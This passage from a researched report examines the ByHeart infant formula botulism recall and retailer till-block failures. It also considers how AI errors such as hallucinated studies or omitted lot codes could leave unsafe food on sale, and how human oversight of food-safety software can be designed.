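Many of the survivors were seriously ill. Investigators reviewed the records of 46 infants and classed 61% as moderate cases and 11% as severe, according to Columbia Gorge News' *Many babies sickened in ByHeart formula botulism outbreak needed more treatment*. Infants with severe cases needed a breathing tube or a surgically placed feeding tube. A third of all the infants went home with a nasal feeding tube.

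No published investigation establishes whether any of the sick infants drank formula bought after the recall. The last known illness began on 29 November. Bill Marler, a food safety lawyer who represents some of the families, gives the incubation period as 3 to 30 days (Marler, in *Is ByHeart Formula still on Store Shelves?*). On that range, the last infant swallowed the spores between 30 October and 26 November. Marler argues that illnesses after mid-November "could well be" due to formula that shops should have removed, but cans bought in October could also have caused them.

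Parents may also have kept using cans they already had, which a sales block cannot prevent. Marler's *4th Botulism Lawsuit filed against ByHeart in Texas Federal Court* describes a lawsuit in which the mother of a four-month-old boy said that "even after the recall, we had some sort of trust in ByHeart". She had assumed that the company had made a minor mistake.

To settle the question, investigators would need the purchase date of each can and the dates the infant drank from it. Shops may already have the purchase dates for families who used a loyalty card or ordered online.

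### What happened to the retailers

The FDA held calls with all four chains between 18 and 20 November, then repeatedly asked for evidence of corrective action. It emailed Target seven times between 20 November and 8 December. In its warning letters, the FDA said that none of the chains had provided this evidence and gave them 15 working days to respond. It also warned that it might seize products or seek an injunction.

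There is no known published record of a seizure, injunction or fine against any of the four retailers over the formula. FDA's *Post-Outbreak Response Activities*, which includes events up to September 2026, lists tests of milk powder and a letter to formula makers, but no further action against retailers. FDA may have accepted the chains' replies privately. Edney (2025), in *Target, Walmart, Whole Foods targeted in ByHeart botulism suits*, reported that Marler planned to add Target, Walmart and Whole Foods to the families' lawsuits. The courts may therefore yet get the records that the public lacks.

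FDA's industry letter also shows a gap in the rules. Food plants and warehouses that must register with FDA generally need a written recall plan that includes effectiveness checks. Businesses that don't have to register, including most shops, don't need a plan, though FDA encourages them to write one. Selling contaminated food is illegal whether or not a business has to register.

From June to August 2026, federal agencies announced that they were investigating four more cases of infant botulism, linked to Nara Organics. Bacteria from one of the infants genetically matched samples from the ByHeart outbreak, and both companies had used the same milk supplier. After Nara recalled its formula, the Georgia Department of Agriculture sent staff to Target's shops and distribution centres across the state to make sure it was gone.

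### When the block works and the food stays

The recall of WanaBana fruit pouches shows why a block isn't enough even when it works at the till. On 29 October 2023 WanaBana recalled all its apple cinnamon puree pouches because they contained extremely high levels of lead, and notified the discount chain Dollar Tree in writing the same day. The pouches were linked to reports of illness in more than 500 children. Some Dollar Tree stores still had them on shelves two months later, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Dollar Tree Left Lead-Tainted Applesauce Pouches On Store Shelves For Weeks* (2024).

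A parent in Kitsap County, Washington, let a child eat a pouch of recalled puree from the shelf while they were still shopping. The electronic block worked as intended at the till, where the store refused payment because of the recall, but by then the child had eaten the puree. FDA's warning letter *Dollar Tree Inc* (2024) cited this complaint and concluded that locking the product at the registers "is not an effective measure" for removing it from the market.

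Dollar Tree's tills also recorded dozens of attempts to buy the pouches between 24 and 30 November, a warning that shoppers were still finding them in stores a month after the recall. By then Dollar Tree had assured FDA that all its stores had pulled and destroyed the product, but some stores told inspectors that headquarters had never notified them. The outside auditor that Dollar Tree hired began checking stores on 13 December, 45 days after the recall notice, and inspectors were still finding pouches on 19 December.

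Dollar Tree's problem was therefore different from the one in New Hampshire. Its block stopped many sales, but the company was slow to act on continued attempts to sell the formula.

### Product codes and lot codes

The barcode on an ordinary can identifies the product and its size, so every can of that kind carries the same number. Manufacturers usually print the lot code separately, and most tills read only the barcode. The Nara recall, for example, covered 16 lot codes but only two product codes, one for each size of can.

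When ByHeart recalled two lots on 8 November, a shop could either block the product code or ask staff to check the lot code on each can. Blocking the product code would also have stopped sales of lots that ByHeart considered safe, while checking cans depended on busy staff comparing long strings of characters. The block was the better choice for a food that might paralyse infants, particularly as ByHeart's market share was so small that a shortage was unlikely. Once the recall covered all lots, a product-code block would have stopped sales of recalled formula only.

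A till can block a single lot only if it can read the lot number. Some barcodes carry the lot number as well as the product number, and Julie Swann argues in Food Safety News' *The information deficit* (2026) that companies should use them much more widely. These barcodes would let a shop block two lots and keep selling the rest, but they would not have helped where a block on the product code failed.

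FDA's food traceability rule also relies on lot codes, but uses them to trace food. Companies that handle certain foods must record a traceability lot code along with details such as the product, quantity, location and date. They must do this at set points, including when they pack, ship, receive or process the food, and normally give FDA the records within 24 hours of a request. Investigators could then follow a single lot of lettuce through the supply chain without matching invoices that list only "shredded iceberg".

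The rule's original compliance date was 20 January 2026. FDA then proposed a 30-month delay, and Congress told the agency not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028, so companies are now working towards that date. Even full compliance would have done little about the ByHeart cans, because infant formula isn't on the list of foods the rule covers and shops don't have to record which lot each shopper buys.

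### Tests that would have exposed the failure

The most direct way to test a block is to try to buy the product. A retailer can rehearse this before any recall by blocking a harmless item and sending people to buy it at a staffed till, at a self-checkout and online. These testers should also try while the store's connection to head office is down, and ask a cashier to override the block. During a real recall, they should try to buy the recalled product itself, because a rehearsal can't show whether somebody has left a product code off the block list.

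Test purchases at a small sample of stores will usually find a common fault but may miss a rare one. If the block failed in one store in ten, buying from 30 randomly chosen stores would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. If it failed in one store in 100, the retailer would need about 300 purchases for a 95% chance. If the New Hampshire failure was the only one, even 300 purchases would probably have missed it.

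Each morning after a block begins, the retailer can search every store's sales records at once for any later sale of the blocked codes. There should be none, so even one is enough to start an investigation. This search would catch a block that never reached a till, but not a cashier who entered the formula as something else. To catch that, the retailer has to compare each store's expected stock with the number of cans that staff removed.

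Refused sales deserve the same daily search, because each one identifies a store that needs a visit. Dollar Tree had this information while its stores were still failing inspections. But a day without refused sales doesn't prove that the product is off the shelf, because perhaps nobody tried to buy it. Somebody still has to check the shelves and stockroom, and confirm that the warehouse has stopped delivering the product.

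The last test is to return a recalled can and track where it goes. If staff put it back on the shelf, the store has a fault that test purchases would not reveal while the electronic block was working.

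## How could an AI error lead to illness or death?

There is no known published case of investigators tracing an illness or death to an AI error in a food recall. It is still fairly clear how such errors could cause harm, because people, laboratories and ordinary software have already made most of them. They would all do so by leaving contaminated food where someone will eat it.

The table lists seven errors. "Seen" in the last column means that the error has happened, whether a person or a system made it. Where that column doesn't mention AI, the idea that AI could make the same error is only an inference.

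| Error | How people come to harm | How long it can stay hidden | Who might notice first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard never flagged | Nobody tests or holds the food | Weeks, or for good if illnesses are scattered | Doctors, or staff who interview patients | Seen in food safety, including tests of AI |
| Wrong food named | Shops remove harmless food and keep selling the real source | About six weeks in 2008 | Investigators, when illnesses continue | Seen in food safety |
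| Contaminated lots left out | Shops and families keep packs they think are safe | Days to months | Someone with a pack from an unlisted lot | Seen in food safety |
| Severity rated too low | Staff act slowly and check few shops | Until a specialist looks again | A scientist who knows the hazard | Seen in a comparable field, with AI (disputed) |
| False statement in a summary or notice | Officials or shoppers rely on it | Minutes if someone checks the source, otherwise indefinitely | Anyone who opens the original | Seen in a comparable field, with AI |
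| Performance decays | More hazards slip through, though nobody changed the software | Months or longer | Whoever compares predictions with recent results | Seen in a comparable field, in a test of AI |
| Shared model or data feed fails | Many organisations miss the same thing at once | About a week in one English case | An organisation that uses another method | Seen in a comparable field |

### Hazards without a precedent

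When ByHeart recalled its first two lots of infant formula in November 2025, it wrote that there was "no historical precedent" for formula causing infant botulism. Federal rules require formula makers to test only for the bacteria *Salmonella* and *Cronobacter*, according to FoodNavigator's *Infant formula recall exposes gaps in food safety oversight* (2025). A model trained on past recalls and test results would therefore have had no examples of botulism in formula to learn from. It would probably have given the formula a low risk score, for much the same reason that nobody had tested for botulism. Staff in California found the link without needing a precedent, by asking what the sick infants had drunk.

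A clean record can also cause a model to make errors. *Is AI 'Food Safe?'* (Ararat, 2024) gives the example of a plant that has never found harmful bacteria. The data look the same whether the plant is clean or its staff have never sampled the spot where the bacteria live.

Software that directs sampling could entrench the mistake. Matt Henderson of the meat company Land O'Frost told IFT's *Optimization, Not Automation* that predictions let him shift samples towards places where contamination is more likely. That is sensible when the budget is fixed. But if a plant stops sampling low-scoring places altogether, it also stops collecting the evidence that could correct a low score, and the model's record will appear to improve every month because nobody finds its misses.

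The FDA's model for harmful bacteria missed more than half of the violations in its test. The misses caused no harm because staff had picked the samples for other reasons and the laboratory found the bacteria anyway. If staff had sampled only the food the model flagged, the contaminated food it missed would have gone on sale.

### The wrong food, missing lots and low ratings

A receipt-reading tool that classified salsa as tomatoes could lead investigators to repeat the mistaken tomato warning of 2008. At least tomato growers would push to correct this kind of error, because they lose money every day that a false warning stands.

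Nobody has the same motive when a recall leaves out contaminated lots. Fortune (2025) reported that ByHeart widened its recall after three days, on FDA's recommendation. Recalls in other outbreaks have taken far longer. Cibum's *Food for Thought* (2026) describes a *Listeria* outbreak whose first known illness dated from August 2024. The first recall took nearly a year, and some later recalls took three or four months. Software could also leave out contaminated lots when it lists those that shared an ingredient, for example if the plant had mixed leftover product into a later batch and recorded that only on paper.

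A severity rating that is too low mostly causes delay. Suppose a firm's software treats an allergen missing from a label as a routine labelling fault. The complaint waits until Monday, and when the firm does recall the product, its plan has staff check one customer in 50 instead of all of them. FDA usually assigns its formal class late, so the firm's own first rating matters more. The device recall models suggest that a low rating could come from the training data. They were trained mostly on Class II records, and a model trained mostly on recalls of middling severity will tend to rate a new one as middling.

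Google's AI summaries of health searches offer a rough parallel. ContentGrip's *Google removes AI Overviews on medical queries* reports that health professionals told The Guardian one kind of summary could lead ill people to think they were healthy. Google removed its summaries for searches such as "normal range for liver blood tests", though reworded searches still produced them for a while. Google disputed much of the criticism, saying its clinicians had found many of the examples accurate and well supported, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. Nobody has shown that a reader came to harm.

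### Elsa's invented studies

The best-known false statements from AI inside a food regulator came from Elsa, the FDA's staff assistant, although the published examples concern drugs. In July 2025 CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees. Three said that Elsa made up studies, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Staff who tested it by asking how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children got confident wrong answers. Some employees found it helpful for meeting notes and summaries.

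Officials responded differently to the concerns about Elsa. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reported that Commissioner Marty Makary said he had not heard those specific concerns and stressed that staff didn't have to use Elsa. Jeremy Walsh, FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa with other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. The health department called CNN's information "mischaracterized and taken out of context" and blamed disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. Gizmodo asked FDA's press office what was inaccurate and got no answer.

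A month earlier Walsh had told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate", meaning that it can't present invented material as fact. In Regulatory Focus' *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025), he then limited the claim to cases where staff pointed Elsa at a library of documents and the system forced it to cite them. Without a library, he said, Elsa could hallucinate like any other model. Forced citations are a safeguard against invented studies because a reader can try to open the source. They are much less effective against a summary that misstates a real document or leaves out a crucial finding. In a recall, officials deciding how dangerous the food is could read a summary of a firm's complaints that omits two hospital admissions.

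The 2025 accounts are good evidence that an FDA assistant has made things up, but they don't reliably show how often today's Elsa does, because the system has changed a good deal since. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, reports that FDA moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude models to Google's Gemini. The 2026 version can search the web and read scanned documents. Turow reports that FDA also has an automated tool, REN Bench, for checking a language model's output against the agency's own data, but no results from those checks appear to be public. When Elsa 4.0 came out, the law firm Hogan Lovells still found it unclear how far the system might invent citations. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among FDA's leaders had since made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

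### Chatbots and recall news

Shoppers can now ask a chatbot whether their food is under recall. There is no known published case from 2025 or 2026 of a chatbot or an AI search summary giving false information about a food recall. This is a little surprising given how many people use these tools.

In the summer of 2026, the journalist Elton Jones tested ChatGPT for the Tom's Guide article *Salmonella and cyclospora outbreaks are spreading*. He asked it to list recent recalls, link to the original announcements and say when it couldn't verify something. Its list included the Taylor Farms lettuce, frozen blueberries and eggs. Jones reported no errors, but he didn't describe checking the list against the official ones. He decided on his own to stop shopping at Lidl, which was an overreaction. The chatbot's advice to check official sites once a week was reasonable for food that keeps but slow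 for lettuce.

AI errors have been documented in other subjects. In July 2026, a Google AI summary falsely stated that an Ontario bakery was about to close for good, and its owner spent days telling customers it wasn't, PPC Land (2026) reported. An older audit found that half of five chatbots' answers to medical questions were inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. That figure is weak evidence about current chatbots because the researchers tested them in February 2025, including models as old as ChatGPT 3.5. PsyPost also notes that they chose fields prone to misinformation.

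The bakery's owner saw the false summary because someone sent her a screenshot. If a chatbot wrongly tells a parent that a can of formula isn't under recall, the parent has no reason to question the answer and nobody else sees it.

### Old models and shared faults

Food hazards can change faster than developers retrain a model. Fortune (2026) reported that *Salmonella* accounted for 12 of 26 food recall notices in August 2026, compared with two in July and one each in August 2024 and August 2025. The foods ranged from radishes and mangoes to granola. These counts are small and don't show that any model failed, but software tuned on the spring's notices would have had to handle a very different mix by the end of the summer. The early version of Elsa had a simpler form of this problem. Some staff found that its training data stopped in April 2024, so it would have had no information about later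 recalls unless someone supplied it.

The data an AI receives can also be false. Food Alert, a British consultancy, has seen people use AI to fake pictures of mould, undercooked meat and foreign objects to claim refunds, according to Food Safety News' *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (2026). These fakes would cause a model that looks for patterns in complaints to raise more false alarms. The greater danger may be that the company then tightens its filter against fakes and starts to discard real complaints as well.

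A fault does the most damage when many organisations share it, because they normally rely on one another to notice what one of them misses. Suppose a milk powder supplier, a chocolate factory and a supermarket each screen the same powder with a model that catches 70% of hazards. If the three models err independently, only 2.7% of hazards (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all of them, compared with 30% if the firms use the same model with the same data. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, and buyers may not know where, because two products with different names can run on the same underlying model.

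Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, a spreadsheet used in England's Covid-19 programme reached its row limit and cut off 15,841 positive cases, up to a fifth of the total, so they were not sent promptly to contact tracers. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) compared areas that lost more cases with areas that lost fewer, and linked the error to more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 extra deaths. These are working-paper estimates based on regional differences, so the true toll could be much lower or higher. Still, the error plausibly killed hundreds of people, even though it was found after about a week and occurred in a program that almost everyone knows how to use.

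Athni warns that an error in finding or combining data on FDA's HALO platform could spread through a whole review instead of staying within one query. This warning is based on reasoning, since nobody has reported such an error at FDA.

### Why a missing alert is so hard to see

On 1 April 2026 FSIS issued a public health alert about dinosaur-shaped chicken nuggets sold at Walmart. Five days later it retracted the alert because of an updated laboratory result, according to a copy of the notice in ClaimWatch's *FSIS Retracts Public Health Alert for Frozen, Ready-to-Eat Chicken Nuggets* (2026). The alert named a product, a lot code and a plant, so the claim could be checked, and the company wanted it checked. If the first result had been a false negative, FSIS would not have issued an alert, and probably nobody would have checked the result again.

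The same holds for a company's AI. A manager can measure the precision of 100 alerts by reviewing them, but not the sensitivity, because the missed hazards are among thousands of records that nobody opened. Suppliers and tired staff also complain about false alarms, but nobody complains about misses, at least for a time. Whoever tunes the software will therefore feel steady pressure to raise the alarm threshold, even if nobody intends to accept more risk.

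An error can go unnoticed for weeks when a laboratory runs many tests and each result looks normal. In September 2021, staff at the Immensa laboratory in Wolverhampton, England, were using the wrong threshold for reporting Covid-19 tests as positive. By 12 October they had wrongly reported about 43,000 results as negative, roughly a tenth of the tests they ran in that period, according to UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*. A later analysis, *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative* tests, put the number at around 39,000.

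The error was hard to spot because a false negative looks the same as a true one. It came to light because many people who received false negatives had already tested positive at home with a different kind of test, but even then it took weeks. Several teams looked into the reports separately, local health officials felt that nobody was treating their concerns as urgent, and the investigators concluded that information available at the time could have exposed the fault sooner. UKHSA estimated that the error led to about 55,000 extra infections, 680 hospital admissions and just over 20 deaths (ITV News' *Investigators estimate 20 deaths and 55,000 infections linked to blunder* (2022)).

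People, not AI, set that threshold, but an alarm threshold in food-screening software could fail in the same way. There is also no equivalent home test for food, so people can't check the first result against a second.

An omission from a summary is harder to spot than an invented study, because it leaves no false reference for a sceptical reader to look up. Discoveries in Health Policy's *News items* (2025) quotes an FDA employee who told CNN that there is "no way to know" whether a one-paragraph Elsa summary of 20 pages has missed something important. A reader could check by reading the 20 pages, but then the summary would save no time.

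Even when someone notices an error, it may not be recorded as an AI error. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found staff using chatbots to draft clinical notes while the system for reporting patient safety incidents had no category for AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026). Outbreak investigators, likewise, look for a food and a processing plant, and have little reason to ask which program ranked the complaints. The lack of any known death from an AI error in a recall is therefore only mildly reassuring, since such errors may be rare or nobody may have looked for them.

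### One missing lot code

Lot codes are easy to confuse. Bill Marler's *ByHeart downplays its involvement in Child Botulism Outbreak* (2025) lists ByHeart's first two recalled lots as 206VABP/251261P2 and 206VABP/251131P2, which differ in two digits and have the same use-by date. ByHeart's notice gave both correctly. The following example is invented.

A company finds *Salmonella* in two lots of milk powder, 5113 and 5126, a week after selling them. Each lot contains 100,000 packs. A quality manager asks a language model to turn the laboratory report, the production log and the shipping records into one list of affected lots. The two codes look alike and share a use-by date, so the model treats 5113 as a misprint of 5126 and leaves it off the list. The manager checks the draft notice against the list, finds that they match, and sends the notice.

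Shop staff now check every pack against the notice, remove lot 5126 and put lot 5113 back on the shelf. A customer who phones about her pack hears that it isn't affected. She might have eaten the powder without any recall, but now she has a reason to trust it. The recall passes its effectiveness checks because every shop truthfully confirms that it has removed the listed lot.

People keep falling ill, which surprises no one at first because the new cases look like late cases from an outbreak the recall has already dealt with. On day 42, a health department tests an open pack from a patient's kitchen and finds *Salmonella*. The code on the bottom is 5113, and the company widens the recall the same day.

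These estimates use the earlier model of a food with a long shelf life, in which a recall removes 60% of the remaining packs. Recalling lot 5113 on day 7 would have averted about 56 illnesses. Recalling it on day 42 averts about 40, so the missing code causes about 16 extra illnesses. At the pooled death rate of 0.7%, one such error in nine would cause a death. If nobody ever reads the code on that patient's pack, the error causes about 56 extra illnesses.

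The manager could have caught the error early by comparing the notice with the laboratory report, which listed two lots, instead of with the model's own list. A shop could also have stopped both lots at the till by blocking the whole product code, if its block worked better than Target's did in New Hampshire. No full sequence like this is on record, although parts of it occurred in the ByHeart recall.

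### Would people make fewer errors?

A tired clerk could omit lot 5113 as easily as an AI could. People named the wrong food in 2008, set the threshold in Wolverhampton and left West Virginia off the lettuce notice. Investigators never identified even the type of food in 13 of the 28 foodborne outbreaks that US regulators announced in 2025, according to Cibum. People also invent recalls. In early 2025, social media posts warned of a huge recall of chicken and eggs that the government was supposedly hiding, but the Agriculture Department said it had issued no such recall (KGTV's *Fact or Fiction*).

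People also have motives that software lacks. *When risk management and consumer trust collide* (2026), a guest article in Food Safety News, notes that companies weigh legal and financial consequences when they decide how broadly to recall. These concerns might still influence whoever sets a model's threshold. Henderson argues that unreviewed chatbot work is no worse than a person's rushed work, and that the person is responsible either way.

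He is right about responsibility, but many copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas rushed clerks make different mistakes, some of which their colleagues catch. Current models would probably make fewer errors than busy staff when copying lot codes from one document to another. There is no good evidence about which would make fewer errors with an unprecedented hazard.

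A fair comparison would give the same incoming complaints, test results and production records to three groups: staff working alone, a model working alone, and staff working with the model. The third group is necessary because people may accept a model's output too readily, so the pair can do worse than either would alone. The records should be newer than the model's training data. Researchers would need to determine the correct answers independently, which includes testing a random sample of the food that no group flagged. They should weight errors by the harm each would have caused, because missing one unsafe lot of infant formula is worse than misspelling many product names.

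Serious errors are rare, which makes it hard to test whether a model makes fewer of them than staff do. If staff omitted an affected lot from 2% of recalls and a model did so in 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 recalls, each handled by both staff and the model, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four years of FDA food recalls at the average rate since 2013. Testing on old recalls whose full scope later became known would be much quicker, as long as researchers alter the names, dates and codes so that the model can't reproduce the answers from its training data.

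## Which decisions should people keep, and can they supervise the rest?

The Science Council, the expert body that advises the UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA), recommends in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* that "all safety critical decisions should be made by humans". The business would name a competent person to own each safety process, and software would work only under that person's supervision. Hal King, a consultant who used to run food safety at Chick-fil-A, agrees. He said in IFT's *Can AI Improve Food Safety?* that he knew of no business that lets AI output inform final decisions of this kind, and that none should.

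The best argument for this view is that people have information the software lacks. A quality manager may remember that contractors left a door open during last night's repairs, or that one of the customers supplies hospitals. A named person can also explain the decision later and has something to lose by getting it wrong. But the council doesn't clearly define "safety-critical". If holding a suspect lot counts as safety-critical, the lot stays on sale until a manager reads the alert.

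That can take a long time. In the earlier fresh food example, if the decision waits from Friday evening until Monday morning, more than a fifth of the illnesses that a recall could have prevented happen anyway. Dombroski (2026), in *From Recall Reaction to Prevention*, describes factory software that avoids such delays. When it flags an ingredient lot on arrival, it finds the production orders that would use the lot and starts a hold, without a manager having to notice the problem first. Dombroski works for QAD, a software company, and gives no error rates. He also leaves judgement calls to people, so he is arguing for automatic holds, which are much easier to justify than automatic recalls. A writer in The National Provisioner, a meat industry magazine, likewise favours automation because manual recalls are slow and error-prone. The ByHeart recall, in which some shop staff put returned cans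 back on the shelf, supports both arguments.

Privacy regulators and legal scholars have a different worry, that the human reviewer may not be much of a safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. Where staff rely heavily on a system's advice, it wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of data protection authorities, resolved that human oversight can't make up for a system that is badly designed or used for the wrong purpose. Schwemer and Koivisto argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that reviewers easily become rubber stamps and that EU law expects almost superhuman vigilance from them.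 Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has pointed out that overseers have many cases and little time, according to the university's Ford School (2025).

These critics mostly have benefits, policing and online platforms in mind, where a laboratory test can't show whether a decision was right. A recall manager can often get a test result within days, so human review should work somewhat better for food. It still depends on the manager paying attention, and researchers now have a fair amount of evidence on how well people do that.

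### What happens when people check an AI's work

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research on aviation and monitoring tasks, which found that people follow wrong advice and overlook problems the system fails to flag. Overlooked problems matter more in food safety, but most of the experiments with AI test only how people respond to wrong advice.

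In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Rating a mammogram requires judgement rather than looking up an answer, so the result applies better to judging how dangerous a recalled food is than to copying lot codes.

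In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to recall paperwork. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the counting rules, although the rules were on the screen.

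A model drawing up a recall list could make similar errors. It might get one digit of a lot code wrong, or copy the code of the neighbouring product. It might also omit a production lot whose only link to the recall is that the plant mixed leftover powder into it. Staff would probably miss this last error most often, and it could be the most dangerous.

Half of the participants knew that the most accurate tenth would receive a £0.75 bonus, but this small incentive made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants rejected fewer suggestions if they had to supply the right figure each time. Beck and colleagues present this as a warning about extra work, but these participants also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). In a recall, missing an affected lot is usually worse than raising a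 needless query, so staff should be able to mark a list as doubtful without having to fix it.

Trained recall staff should do better than online gig workers. But four of the last seven suggestions in the experiment were wrong, whereas real recall lists contain far fewer errors, and people tend to search less well for something they rarely find.

Reviewers also tend to check less when they believe a system rarely makes mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When told the true rate, they looked up at least one thing in all 40 reviews. When told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases, compared with none when they knew the true rate. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the results are weak evidence about people, but the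 same effect is plausible in both. A supplier that advertises "97% accuracy" may therefore discourage its customers from checking.

Better design can help a little. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious planted errors in three of them. In the trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and a red, amber or green light beside each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the colours came from three other language models' ratings, so these doctors got more information as well as a reminder to be careful. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in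 medical education, explanations from the AI don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

There is no known published experiment of this kind with food recall staff. The nearest evidence is a handful of incidents that Patruno described to a European Food Safety Authority discussion group in June (*False Negatives, Real Consequences*, 2026). Patruno is deputy head of CLITRAVI, a trade body for European meat processors. On one cooked ham line, an AI system approved the meat's internal temperature for five hours while the sensor was out of calibration, and the company found the mistake only after shipping the ham. It then went back to a less automated process. At a plant in eastern Europe, staff running a test relied on a system that missed *Listeria*, but routine human follow-up caught it before the batch left. Patruno named neither company, so outsiders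 cannot check the details.

### How many alerts can one person check?

In the earlier invented example, the model raised 20,880 alerts at its looser setting. Checking them all at five minutes each would take one person 1,740 hours, or nearly a year of work. The reviewer would find a real hazard about once every two hours.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 20,880 | 2,698 |
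| Hours at five minutes each | 1,740 | 225 |
| Minutes per alert if staff have 1,740 hours | 5 | 39 |
| Real hazards among the alerts | 900 | 700 |
| Share of those that reviewers recognise (invented) | 70% | 95% |
| Hazards that lead to action | 630 | 665 |

With 39 minutes per alert, a reviewer could phone the customer, look up the lot and ask the plant about it. If that raises the share of real hazards that reviewers recognise from 70% to 95%, the stricter setting leads to action on more hazards, even though the model misses more of them. The looser setting does better only if hurried reviewers recognise at least 74%. So a company choosing an alarm threshold needs to know both the model's error rates and how well its staff perform at the pace the threshold imposes, but hardly anyone measures the second.

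### Which actions software may take alone

Whether a person or the AI makes a decision should depend on what happens if the decision is wrong and how easily someone can undo it. The table shows one proposed division.

| Action | What software may do | What a person must do | Harm if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold stock | Start the hold at once | Confirm or lift it by a deadline | Waste and late deliveries |
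| Widen a recall's scope | Hold the extra lots and propose the change | Decide whether to recall what customers already have | More waste, perhaps a shortage |
| Publish a warning | Draft it | Check it against the laboratory report and approve it | People avoid the wrong food and keep eating the unsafe one |
| Narrow a scope | Collect the evidence | Two people agree, using evidence from outside the model | People eat unsafe food that they believe is safe |
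| Clear a suspect lot | Collect the evidence | Rely on a test suited to the hazard, or a corrected record | Unsafe food goes back on sale |

In effect, the table's rule is that software may hold food but only a person may release it. The argument for this rule is that the food's owner will soon complain about a needless hold, while a wrongful release, like any missed hazard, can go unnoticed until people fall ill.

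A public warning stops food too, but it should still need a person's approval. The 2008 tomato warning misdirected shoppers for weeks, and a company can lift a hold far more quietly than it can retract a public warning. Scripps News' *Two-thirds of Americans are avoiding food categories after recalls. Here's what's changing* (September 2026) describes shoppers avoiding categories of food, not just the recalled product. Sylvain Charlebois, a Canadian professor of food policy, expects AI surveillance to uncover more problems, which may increase recalls in the short term (the Manitoba Co-operator's *Artificial intelligence could cut down food recalls — or make them explode* (2025)). Many of those recalls would be justified, but shoppers who hear warnings every day may start to ignore them.

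The rule cannot be applied literally to all food. Land O'Frost can have a person decide that its meat is safe before any of it leaves the plant, as Matt Henderson told IFT. FDA could not do that at the border, where PREDICT already releases low-risk imports without review. Spending five minutes on each of 15 million import lines would take 1.25 million hours a year, the work of about 700 people. The rule can therefore cover only food that has already come under suspicion. Other food is released by default, so a rule about who lifts holds will not catch hazards that never triggered a hold.

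The rule also needs a broad definition of release. Software that closes a complaint as a duplicate, or downgrades it from "urgent" to "routine", can leave suspect food on sale just as lifting a hold can. Raising the alarm threshold has the same effect on every lot that falls below the new threshold. A person should approve these changes as well.

### What the rule costs

If nobody reviews a hold by its deadline and it lapses, the software has in effect released the food, but keeping the hold in place may let perishable food such as lettuce rot. For hazards that can kill, the hold should continue and the alert should go to an on-call deputy, even though some food will spoil. The company can limit the loss by setting short deadlines for perishable food and by not using automatic holds for minor defects such as a crooked label.

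Holds also pile up. If software holds 20 lots a day and staff can investigate only 15, a backlog of 150 lots builds up in 30 days. The warehouse fills, the sales team gets angry, and staff start to clear lots without investigating them properly. If reviewers wrongly clear 30% of 900 real hazards, 270 go back on sale, and the automatic hold has only delayed their sale. The company has to limit automatic holds to the number its staff can investigate.

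If the company doesn't do this, staff may solve the problem themselves. Patruno says that systems designed to detect anything unusual raise many false alarms in food factories, because production varies for harmless reasons, and that operators respond by disabling or overriding them. Switching off an alarm should therefore require a named person's approval and an expiry time. Ignoring an alert is also risky for the company, because lawyers may later use the alert to show that managers knew about the danger.

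Holding products can cause shortages, so there should be a limit on how much software can hold without a person's approval. Software could safely hold a single lot of infant formula, or everything from a maker as small as ByHeart. If it held the entire output of a company that feeds a fifth of the country's formula-fed infants, parents might dilute what they had left or switch to something worse. A person should decide whether to impose a hold that large before it begins, while consulting the regulator by phone.

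### Treating the software as a control point

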